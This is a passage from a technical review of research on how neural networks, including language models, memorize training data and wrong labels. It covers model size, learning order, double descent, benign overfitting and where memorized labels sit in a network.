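The large model's head start matters a good deal at the 60% threshold and very little at 90%. If guessing were responsible for the speed-up, size should make the most difference at low thresholds. Tirumala and colleagues found the opposite for causal models. (Low thresholds are harder to compare, since every model passes them within a few epochs.)

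*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) separates memorization from better prediction more directly. It measures the share of training passages that GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters can continue correctly from a prompt. A tenfold increase in size raised this share by 19 percentage points. The researchers gave the same test to GPT-2 models of comparable sizes, which had trained on similar but different text. If better prediction explained the trend, GPT-2 should have shown a similar one, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the larger GPT-Neo models had memorized more of their data. This is evidence about how completely models memorize rather than how fast, because the models had all finished training.

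### Random strings

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied memorization speed by repeatedly training language models on strings of random letters, which general knowledge can't help to predict. The models came from several families and included Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

Learning went through two phases. In the first, called the guessing phase, most models learned which letters the string contained and predicted them at random, which gives about 4% accuracy with 26 letters. In the second, the models learned which letter came at each position, and accuracy rose toward 100%. Within a family, larger models tended to memorize the strings faster.

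The experiment avoids several problems with the other timing studies. Each string is a single training example, so one pass is one step, and differences in batch size can't affect the count. Speicher and colleagues also searched for the learning rate at which each model converged fastest. Storage isn't a constraint either, because a string of 1,024 random letters carries about 4,800 bits, and a model with 70 million parameters could store more than 100 million bits even at 2 bits per parameter. Any difference between models is therefore a difference in how fast they memorize.

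The strings that were easiest to guess were the slowest to memorize. A model can reach 50% accuracy by guessing when a string uses only two letters, yet Pythia-1B didn't fully memorize such strings in 100 passes, while it did memorize strings made from 26 different letters. Higher accuracy early in training is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly a model will memorize the exact tokens.

Prior training also sped up memorization. Pythia-1B initially needed 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy on a 26-letter string, but only 8 after memorizing 15 other strings. Pretrained models were also faster than untrained ones. Speed on arbitrary data therefore depends on what a model has already learned as well as its size, although most of the theory in the previous section starts from random parameters.

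Random strings resemble random labels more closely than ordinary text does, but they lack the conflict in the "Canberra" example because a model has no prior reason to expect a different letter. Speicher and colleagues describe the effect of size as a tendency and list it among several factors that affect memorization, so their result is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular rate.

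### Causal estimates on Pythia

For natural text, Feldman's memorization score would remove the effect of guessing, but the retraining it requires takes far too much computation for a large language model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy.

Let Y_c(g) be the average log-probability that a model gives, at checkpoint c, to sequences it trained on at step g. Let Y_c(held-out) be the same average for sequences it never trained on. The estimated effect of training on the first group is

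[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_{g−1}(held-out)]

If the average log-probability rises by 30 for the training sequences and by 25 for the held-out sequences over this period, the model's general improvement accounts for 25 of the 30 and memorization for the other 5. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first. It gives only an average effect for each group and does not measure effects on individual sequences.

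Lesci and colleagues used this method to measure memorization in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They used about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and evaluated each model at 96 checkpoints during the first pass through the data. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. They found no lasting effect in the smallest model. In the others, the effect declined after the model had seen the text and leveled off after about 25,000 steps.

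The results answer the main part of the objection, because they show that size affects memorization even after general improvement is subtracted. They don't establish speed, T(N, τ), because Lesci and colleagues measured the strength of memory after one pass, not the number of passes needed to reach a threshold. The stronger effect of one exposure suggests, but doesn't show, that larger models would need fewer exposures.

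Timing also complicates the comparison between model sizes, because the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Lesci and colleagues treat text seen between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the later one, so they measure the "instantaneous" effect about 500 steps after exposure on average. A larger model could score higher because it learned more from the text or because it forgot less of it before the measurement.

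### Learning faster or forgetting less

Eichin and colleagues' study, from September 2026, tries to separate these possibilities. When a training step changes the parameters, the resulting change in the loss on a given sequence is

−(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the sequence's loss responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would most reduce that loss. Alignment is positive when the update helps the model predict the sequence and negative when the update makes the model forget it. Eichin and colleagues split each update into the parts due to the sequence, the other training text and weight decay, and computed the effect of each.

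The researchers studied six Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorized if the fully trained model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they chose 64 memorized sequences and 64 others, with half of each group appearing more than five times in the training data.

In the billion-parameter model, the alignment between a sequence and the update from training on it was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences with many copies, about 0.25 for memorized sequences with few copies, and about 0.18 for sequences the model didn't memorize. The rest of the training data pushed the model away from the sequences with many copies, so it kept forgetting them and needed the repetitions. This effect was small for the rarer memorized sequences. Other text and weight decay caused less forgetting in larger models, which agrees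 with the findings of Tirumala and colleagues and of Lesci and colleagues.

Eichin and colleagues, however, say that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster. They present learning curves for each model size but don't report a speed for each model or test the difference. They also drew a separate sample of memorized sequences for each model, which makes the comparison hard to interpret because a larger model memorizes more sequences, probably including harder ones that a small model never learns.

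A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the apparent order. Suppose a small model memorizes only 10 easy sequences, after 10,000 steps on average. A large model memorizes the same 10 after 5,000 steps, and another 30 hard ones after 40,000. The large model's average is 31,250 steps, about three times the small model's, although it memorized the 10 shared sequences twice as fast. A fair comparison would track the same sequences in every model, including those that some models never memorize.

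The method has other sources of uncertainty. The published Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated single updates, leaving out one part of that state and estimating another. They also couldn't reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that an earlier dataset listed as memorized, perhaps because of small numerical differences between computers.

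The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Tirumala and colleagues count passes through a dataset, and a model can forget between passes. Suppose each exposure raises a model's score for a particular token by 2, and the model outputs that token once the score reaches 3. Suppose also that a small model keeps a quarter of its score until the next pass, and a large one keeps half.

| Score after exposure number | Small model | Large model |
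|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| Many | 2.67 | 4 |

Both models learn the same amount from each exposure, but only the large one fits the token, which it does on the second pass. Less forgetting could therefore be enough to make memorization more complete and, counted in passes, faster. If real models behave this way, size should matter most when a wrong label appears rarely, because training on other examples can overwrite it between appearances. None of these studies tests this prediction with labels known to be wrong, and Eichin and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings apply to noisy labels.

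## Whether right labels are learned before wrong ones

A network that learns general patterns before it memorizes exceptions will, for a time, answer correctly even on examples with wrong training labels. Stopping training during that period gives a model that the wrong labels have barely affected. If the network memorizes everything at once, there is no such period.

The loss may explain why the period begins and ends. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the label. Its gradient pushes up the label's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 similar photographs of cats, 95 labeled "cat" and 5 labeled with other classes at random.

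| Stage | Probability of "cat" | Push from the 95 right labels | Push from the 5 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.10 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| After learning what cats look like | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.0 |

Early in training, the right labels have the most influence on the network, and they all change it in the same direction. Once the network has learned the pattern, the right labels have almost no effect, and the wrong labels drive most of the remaining changes. The wrong labels are inconsistent with each other, so the network can fit them only by using details of individual photographs.

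A larger network may learn the pattern sooner and also memorize the wrong labels sooner, so its period of correct answers on mislabeled examples may both start and end earlier. Evidence that larger networks memorize faster therefore doesn't show that this period is shorter.

### Four-digit addition with wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 sums such as 1234 + 4321 = 5555. In the main experiment, 5% of the sums had a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. They scored only the first digit, because a model given the correct first digit completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly.

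By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never trained on their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end of training, at step 12,000, it fitted almost all the right and wrong labels and still answered new sums almost perfectly.

One epoch took about 20 steps, so the model had trained on each wrong label roughly 250 times before it started to memorize them at around step 5,000. Du and colleagues say the model answered nearly all the mislabeled sums correctly at step 1,000, so the period of correct answers probably lasted around 4,000 steps. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results.

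Their second task used questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data included the separate facts needed to work out each answer, and 5% or 10% of the questions had a random wrong answer. The order was the same, although the model never answered all the mislabeled questions correctly.

On the addition task, a model with four layers and a width of 256 memorized every wrong label, while one with eight layers and a width of 128 did not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider models memorize better. But the comparison doesn't separate width from total size, because the wider model also had more parameters. A transformer layer has roughly 12 times the square of its width in parameters, which gives about 3.1 million for the wider model and 1.6 million for the deeper one. Du and colleagues also don't report when memorization began in models of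 different sizes, so their results don't show whether size shortens the period of correct answers.

### How memorized answers build on correct ones

After memorizing the wrong labels, the model still computed many of the correct answers internally. Du and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which converts the numbers in an intermediate layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last. In the next-to-last layer, the prediction was correct for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and matched the wrong label for about 10%. In the last layer, it matched the wrong label for almost all of them. They found the same pattern in a model of about half a billion parameters that used the Qwen2.5-0.5B design and was trained from scratch.

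The memorized answers also depended on the steps of the correct calculation. To answer the question about Adam correctly, the model first has to identify his mentor. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal numbers, the probability of the memorized answer fell substantially, though by less than the probability of correct answers to new questions. A model that had simply stored a wrong answer to the whole question wouldn't need the mentor's identity.

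For addition, they traced the change to individual hidden units. One of the wrong labels was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). On this sum, the value of the unit that mattered most for the label fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterward, while the unit's overall pattern of responses to other sums stayed much the same. If a model memorizes by making small changes to a calculation it already performs, it makes sense that it learns the calculation first.

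### The reverse order in modular arithmetic

Liu and Lu found that networks learning addition modulo 113 fitted wrong labels slightly before right ones. Their experiment differs from the four-digit one in several ways.

| | Modular addition | Four-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | Random | Random |
| Network | One hidden layer | Transformer with four layers |
| Examples per step | The whole training set | About 5% of the training set |
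| Form of the numbers | A separate symbol for each number | Digits |
| Share of possible sums in training | 50% | 0.25% |
| Fitted first | Wrong labels, by a small margin | Right labels |

Both experiments started from random parameters, so pretraining can't explain the difference, but batch size might. Liu and Lu argue that using the whole training set at every step can favor the wrong labels, and they report that a three-layer network trained this way on MNIST also fitted the wrong labels first. That would mean the reversal isn't specific to modular arithmetic. However, accidental matches could account for nearly all of the wrong labels the network fitted, so it remains unclear whether large batches are enough to reverse the order.

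The task may also affect whether right labels are learned first. In four-digit addition, the first digit of the answer depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. These have only 16 combinations, each appearing about 2,500 times in the training set. Learning them gives about 50% accuracy, so the network can make quick progress with a simple pattern. Modular addition has no similar shortcut, because each number is a separate symbol and each pair appears at most once.

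Networks trained on modular addition can also show grokking, in which they memorize the training set first and learn the general rule much later. Du and colleagues cite grokking as an exception to the order they observed. While a network is memorizing answers one by one, a right answer is as arbitrary as a wrong one, so there is no reason for it to learn the right ones first.

Grokking may not fully explain the reversal, though. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the possible sums modulo 97 for training and reports that networks trained on larger shares generalize without the delay. Liu and Lu used 50%, and the wrong labels' lead was clearest at low noise rates, when most training answers were right.

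A network may also learn part of the rule before its answers show it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines the wave patterns in the weights of modular-addition networks. The offsets of these waves followed the correct relationship before the networks could answer new sums, and largely kept to it under heavy label noise. Idealized networks built from the offsets reached 95.8% accuracy, while the originals had 0.40%. Some of the improvement may come from the clean wave shapes the researchers supplied.

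Training the same network on both tasks, with small batches and with the full training set, would show how much each factor contributes.

### Three phases in fine-tuning BERT

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied the order of learning in BERT, an early pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it to find the names of people, places and organizations in text, after shuffling up to 50% of the labels at random. Training had three phases:

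- **Fitting.** Performance rose quickly on both the training set and the validation set.
- **Settling.** Performance leveled off on both sets, and BERT gave correct answers for the mislabeled words. In the third and fourth epochs, it fitted no new training examples at any noise rate.
- **Memorization.** BERT began to fit the wrong labels, and its validation performance fell.

With 30% noise, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than without noise. The phase seemed shorter when more labels were wrong. During this phase, the loss on mislabeled examples was so much higher that a simple clustering of the losses could reliably identify those examples.

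BERT had a settling phase only when it was pretrained, and the same architecture performed worse when trained from random parameters. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same three phases as BERT. However, a pretrained ResNet began memorizing wrong labels immediately when Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Pretraining therefore doesn't always produce a long period of correct answers, and the four-digit addition experiment shows that such a period can occur without pretraining.

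BERT was also slow to learn right labels when they were rare. In one dataset, it needed at least 25 examples of a type of name before it predicted that type at all, and its performance leveled off at around 100 examples. In these experiments, common patterns were learned before exceptions, and right labels came first only because most of them follow a common pattern. Stopping training before a model memorizes wrong labels can therefore also prevent it from learning unusual right ones.

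Tänzer and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their experiments show how pretraining affects the length of the period but not how size does.

### Model size in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three pretrained models on data with wrong labels. One task was to classify 10,000 reviews as positive or negative, with some labels flipped. The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test reviews after three epochs.

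| Model | Parameters | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The accuracy lost to noise has no clear trend with model size. At 40% noise, the largest model lost the least, but the middle one lost more than the smallest. In question answering, replacing 30% of the answers with unrelated ones reduced Llama-2's score from 85.7 to 52.2, while GPT-2's fell only from 35.5 to 32.6.

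Chance variation could hide or create a trend. When the researchers repeated the 40% review experiment on Llama-2 with three other random seeds, its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The models also differed in family, batch size and learning rate. The wrong labels in the main experiments may not have been placed at random, because GPT-2's accuracy of 75.5% matches the study's result for flipping the labels of especially influential examples. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen examples gave 82.3%.

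The study measures accuracy at the end of fine-tuning and doesn't track when each model fitted the wrong labels, so high accuracy could mean that a model had not yet memorized them, or that it had memorized them without much harm to its other answers.

*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer effect of size, but it did not use wrong labels. It measured how well one can guess whether a text was in the training set, which is called membership inference. The simplest version treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the set. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

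The table shows scores for GPT-2 models after five epochs on Wikipedia text. In the middle column, only the output layer changed during training. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Parameters | All parameters trained | Output layer only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 345 million | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 762 million | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
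| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

(One passage of the paper instead gives a rise from 0.89 to 0.98 for training all parameters, which doesn't match its table.)

When all the parameters were trained, the larger models memorized much more in the same number of epochs. With LoRA, size made almost no difference within the GPT-2 family, although the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.79. With methods that train only a short set of inputs placed before the text, scores stayed near 0.5 for every model. Limiting the number of trainable parameters may therefore delay or prevent memorization.

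If wrong labels behave like this text, a larger model would stop giving correct answers for mislabeled examples after fewer epochs of full fine-tuning. But wrong labels may behave differently, because they usually conflict with what a pretrained model already predicts, and ordinary text rarely does. Hou and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model size, so they did not test whether a smaller model could catch up if its learning rate were higher.

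### Why better networks can take longer to memorize

There is strong evidence that a network takes longer to memorize a wrong label if it is better at the task. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) compared two networks with the same architecture. One, trained on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, had a test accuracy of 95.4%. The other, trained with 50% label noise, had a test accuracy of 58.4%. The researchers then trained both on one new photograph of a deer labeled "cat". The less accurate network fitted the label after 2 steps, and the more accurate one after 99. More accurate networks typically fitted correctly labeled photographs faster than less accurate ones did.

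Forouzesh and colleagues turned this into a measure called susceptibility. At intervals during ordinary training, they take one extra step on a batch of randomly labeled images, record how much the loss on that batch falls, and then discard the step. Susceptibility is the average of these falls. Among networks of many designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, it correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels they fitted.

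Accuracy alone may not explain the difference between 2 and 99 steps. The less accurate network had already trained on many wrong labels, and practice can speed up memorization. Speicher and colleagues found that a language model memorized random strings faster after memorizing others.

Forouzesh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about a wide two-layer network that trains on one set of labels and then on random labels for the same inputs. According to their result, the noisier the first set of labels, the lower the loss on the random labels after a given number of steps.

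The linear equation for wide networks suggests that this advantage may not last. If the network's outputs start near zero, and it trains for k steps on the first labels and q steps on the random ones, the expected squared error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is

(1 − ηλ)^(2q) × [1 + (1 − (1 − ηλ)^k)² p²]

where η is the learning rate and p is the projection of the first labels onto the eigenvector. The 1 in the brackets comes from the random labels and is the same for every network. The other term comes from what the network learned earlier and now has to unlearn. True labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the network learns them thoroughly but also unlearns them quickly.

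For example, suppose η is 0.5, k is 10, the true labels lie entirely along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and random labels lie almost entirely along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.02. After one step on the new labels, the network trained first on true labels has an extra squared error of about 0.25 per example, compared with 0.01 for a network trained first on random labels. By the fourth step, the network trained first on true labels has the smaller extra error. The photograph experiment is therefore better evidence of lasting resistance than this simplified theory.

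These findings are compatible with faster memorization in larger networks. As in the "Canberra" example, the number of steps a network needs to switch to a wrong label is roughly the correct answer's lead divided by how much each step reduces that lead.

In the photograph experiment, the networks were the same size but differed in how large a lead the correct answer had. In experiments that start from random parameters and use only random labels, no answer has much of a lead, so size mainly affects how much each step reduces it. A larger pretrained model may both start with a larger lead and reduce it more per step. If its lead is three times that of a small model and each step removes twice as much, it takes 1.5 times as many steps to switch. If its lead is only 1.5 times as large, it takes three quarters as many steps as the small model.

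The effect of model size on the period of correct answers could therefore depend on the task. If a small and a large model answer a question with equal confidence, the larger one would probably switch to the wrong label first. When only the larger model can answer the question, the smaller one has no initial preference for the correct answer to overcome. None of these studies measured how long this period lasts in models of several sizes trained on the same wrong labels.

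### Human mistakes

When people make the labeling mistakes, correct labels often outnumber wrong ones by a smaller margin among similar images. Wei and colleagues compared the human labels they collected for CIFAR-10 with synthetic labels that confused each pair of classes at the same rates. The same share of trucks was labeled "automobile" in both sets, for example, but people were more likely to mislabel trucks that look like automobiles, while the synthetic errors were assigned to trucks at random.

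A ResNet-34 memorized the images more readily when trained on the human labels. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making more mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. A network is probably also less sure of the right answer for these images, so it needs less training to switch to the wrong one. Learning patterns first also doesn't protect a network from human mistakes that follow a pattern.

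The difference also affected accuracy on new images. With 40% noise, ordinary training reached 77.7% with the human labels and about 86.7% with the synthetic ones. With 9% noise, the gap was 4.4 percentage points. On the companion dataset with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points with 40% noise, so results from synthetic errors are more misleading for some datasets than for others.

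## When a memorized wrong label changes answers on new inputs

A network that has memorized the wrong label for a training photograph may still classify new photographs correctly. The harm from a memorized wrong label depends on how many new inputs it affects and on whether similar training examples have the same wrong label.

### The nearest-neighbor rule

The nearest-neighbor rule, the simplest classifier that memorizes, gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It therefore fits every training label, right or wrong, as long as no two examples have identical inputs. A cat photograph mislabeled "dog" changes the answer only for new photographs that are more similar to it than to any other training example.

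Each of these regions may be small, but together they cover every possible input. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, about 20% of new inputs will have a mislabeled nearest neighbor.

A slightly different rule does much better on new inputs. It returns the stored label for a training example and the majority label of the 15 nearest training examples for any other input. This rule also fits every wrong label. But with two classes and 20% of the labels flipped, at least 8 of the 15 neighbors have wrong labels only about 0.4% of the time when all 15 belong to the same true class.

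| Rule | Wrong labels fitted | Errors on new inputs, 20% of labels flipped at random | Errors on new long-haired cats, if all those in training have the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 100% | about 20% | nearly all |
| Vote of 15, with stored exceptions | 100% | about 0.4% | nearly all |

A vote among neighboring training examples only helps if the labeling errors are scattered. If long-haired cats are consistently mislabeled, most of the neighbors of a new long-haired cat will have wrong labels too. A network can learn such a pattern as a rule, as student models do when they repeat a weak supervisor's errors on new questions.

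Image networks can behave much like the nearest-neighbor rule. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then gave each cat a 30% chance of being labeled "object". Since a tenth of the images are cats, 3% of all labels were wrong. After they trained a wide ResNet to fit every label, it classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. Its answers on other animals were largely unaffected, even though the labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

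The network's answers on new images had about the same distribution as the training labels, errors included, even though the best strategy would have been to call every cat an animal, the label on 70% of the cats in the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behavior in kernel methods and decision trees, and proved a version of it for the nearest-neighbor rule.

Not every network copies its errors to new inputs this way. In the four-digit addition experiment, the model memorized nearly all the wrong answers and still answered new sums almost perfectly. Addition follows an exact rule, and its wrong answers were scattered, whereas every mislabeled cat had the same wrong label. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Memorized errors can also spoil the answers of a network that has learned the right rule. In modular addition with 80% noise, the network did badly on new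 sums even though its weights contained a nearly perfect solution.

### Test error near the size that just fits the labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, studied how network size changes the harm from wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0 to 20% of the training labels wrong. They drew each wrong label once, at random from the other classes, and kept it for every cropped or mirrored copy of the image. All the networks trained for 4,000 epochs at the same learning rate. They also tested smaller convolutional networks and translation models.

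With wrong labels in the training set, the error on new images fell as the networks widened, then rose to a peak, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent. The peak came near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can first fit nearly all of its training labels.

Networks well below the threshold avoid much of the harm because they don't fit the wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small convolutional networks mostly fitted correct labels and fitted almost none of the wrong ones.

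More label noise made the peak in test error higher and moved it to larger networks, since wrong labels take more capacity to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same shift for five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Without added noise, the ResNets' test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100. Nakkiran and colleagues think wrong labels are just one way of making a dataset hard for a network to fit.

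The threshold also depends on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a procedure T as

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T has an average training error of at most ε on n examples

The choice of ε = 0.1 has no strong theoretical basis. Longer training raises the number of examples a network can fit, so the error of a sufficiently large network on new images can peak during a single run. It falls at first, rises as the network approaches a complete fit, and then falls again. For a medium-sized network that barely fits the labels, the error never falls a second time, so it is better to stop training early. Stopping at the best moment also usually removes the peak in error across network sizes.

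Some double-descent charts exaggerate the errors because they use test labels that are also noisy. If a network's true error is e, its error measured against labels with noise rate p and K classes is

p + e × (1 − p − p/(K − 1))

At 15% noise on CIFAR-10, a perfect network would appear to have 15% error, and one with 10% true error would appear to have 23%. The peak stays in the same place because the formula only rescales the curve.

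### How extra parameters can limit the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold can fit all the labels in effectively only one way, so forcing it to fit wrong labels disrupts its answers everywhere. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and gradient descent can find one that memorizes the errors with less damage. In support of this, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped a great deal near the threshold, as expected if each network's mistakes came from arbitrary details of its training.

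This explanation has a firm basis for linear models but remains a conjecture for deep networks. As a simple linear example, suppose every input contains a strong pattern that identifies its class, plus p random numbers unrelated to the class. The n training examples have labels +1 or −1, and a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong. The model fits every label exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so.

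To fit a wrong label, the model has to use the random numbers of that particular example. A new input has different random numbers, but they overlap slightly with those of the training examples, and this produces interference. On a new input, the pattern contributes about 1 − 2ρ in the right direction, while the interference has a standard deviation of about

√(4ρ(1 − ρ) × n/(p − n))

The interference becomes very large as p approaches n, because the model then needs large weights to fit the labels, and it shrinks as p grows beyond n. The table gives the resulting error on new inputs when 20% of the training labels are wrong, assuming a large dataset and a very strong pattern.

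| Parameters per example (p/n) | Wrong labels fitted | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 41% |
| 2 | 100% | 23% |
| 5 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 17 | 100% | 0.1% |

All five models reproduce every wrong label, but their error rates on new inputs range from 41% to almost zero. The same effect might explain why perceptrons trained on noisy MNIST data had to be larger to reach their best validation accuracy.

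In real networks, a memorized wrong label probably also changes the answers on very similar inputs. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* found that in the largest networks the loss was nearly flat around each training example, so a slightly altered copy of a mislabeled photograph would probably get the wrong label too. This does little harm on average if new photographs are rarely that similar to a training image.

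### Benign overfitting and its limits

Overfitting is benign when a model fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost as well as possible. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) studied this in two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on well-separated classes with a constant fraction of wrong labels.

Such results depend on two main conditions. Parameters must greatly outnumber examples, with the ratio p/n growing without limit as the dataset grows. The pattern separating the classes must also be strong enough, because adding random numbers to the inputs eventually obscures a weak one. According to *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022), earlier theorems for correctly labeled data require the pattern's strength, relative to the variation within a class, to be at least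 (p/n)^(1/4).

Wen and colleagues proved that overfitting stops being benign if parameters and examples grow in proportion. They studied a linear classifier on inputs of the form

x = yμ + ε

where y is the true class (+1 or −1), μ is the pattern and ε is random variation. Each training label has a chance ρ of being flipped. For a fixed ratio r = p/n, the error of the fully trained classifier on correctly labeled new inputs is at least

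min{2.3%, (ρ/(cr)) × exp(−cr/ρ)}

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The size of the dataset does not appear in this bound, so collecting more data and adding parameters at the same rate can't remove the harm. A higher ratio r lowers the bound, as in the linear example above. If all the training labels are right, the error falls toward zero as the dataset grows. It also falls toward zero with wrong labels if training stops at a suitable point during the first epoch.

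In their experiments, Wen and colleagues use a looser definition, calling overfitting benign if validation accuracy doesn't drop as the network fits more training examples. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 overfit benignly by this definition, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs did not, and they suspect wrong labels in ImageNet are the cause. When they flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, validation accuracy also rose and then dropped, more sharply at higher noise rates.

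Widening a ResNet by up to four times, with the noise rate kept at 20%, improved accuracy at the end of training but hardly changed the best accuracy reached during training. With early stopping, the smaller network was therefore about as good. In this experiment, the larger network did better at the end of training because memorizing the wrong labels harmed it less.

The theorem doesn't show how many parameters a real network needs. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million, or more than 200 per CIFAR-10 image, and its accuracy still dropped when a tenth of the labels were wrong. In the linear example, 17 parameters per training example were enough to make the harm negligible with a fifth of the labels wrong. Wen and colleagues say it is unclear how parameter counts in the linear model relate to those in neural networks.

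*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) found that when the noise rate is high enough for the size of the dataset, test loss rises again after the second descent as width increases. Because of this "final ascent", a network of intermediate width does best. Randomly removing some of the trainable parameters also improved predictions under label noise.

In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) argue that harmful overfitting is rare in practice in networks with many parameters, and try to explain why. Earlier models predicted that it would be more common, with overfitting becoming harmful once noise passed a sharp threshold relative to the useful features. Xu and Chen let the amount of noise differ between classes and found that a network can use some of it to classify rare kinds of examples better. The noise here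 is variation in the inputs, so the result helps explain why memorizing unusual examples can be useful, but it doesn't show when memorized wrong labels change answers on new inputs.

### Where memorized labels sit in a network

If a network stored its wrong labels separately from its general rules, one could remove them without affecting its other answers. Earlier studies had suggested that the last few layers do most of the memorizing. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two ResNets and an image transformer on three image datasets, with 10% of the labels changed at random.

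The researchers first restored each layer of a fully trained network, one at a time, to its state at an earlier epoch. Restoring the last layers had little effect on the share of wrong labels the network fitted. The layers that mattered most differed between networks but were similar for right and wrong labels.

In a second test on a ResNet-9, they reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, while keeping the other layers fixed. For most of the layers they tested this way, the network still reproduced nearly all the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never trained on them. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

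Maini and colleagues switched off individual units, or whole channels in convolutional layers, until the network changed its answer for a given image. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The important units were spread over several layers. Switching off those for a mislabeled image did less damage to the network's other answers than switching off those for a correctly labeled image.

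This led them to a training method that reserves some units for memorization. Each training image has its own small set of these units, which are active only when the network trains on that image. The remaining units are always active. After training, they switched off all the reserved units. SVHN, in the table below, is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Wrong labels fitted, reserved units on | Off | Accuracy on new images, reserved units on | Off |
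|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Switching off the units reserved for memorization raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images by 3.4 percentage points and made almost no difference on SVHN. If the CIFAR-10 network had mislabeled new images at the 10% noise rate of its training labels, one would expect a gain of about 8 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the reserved units also stored some correct labels. Without them, the share of correct labels the network fitted on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the lost images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset.

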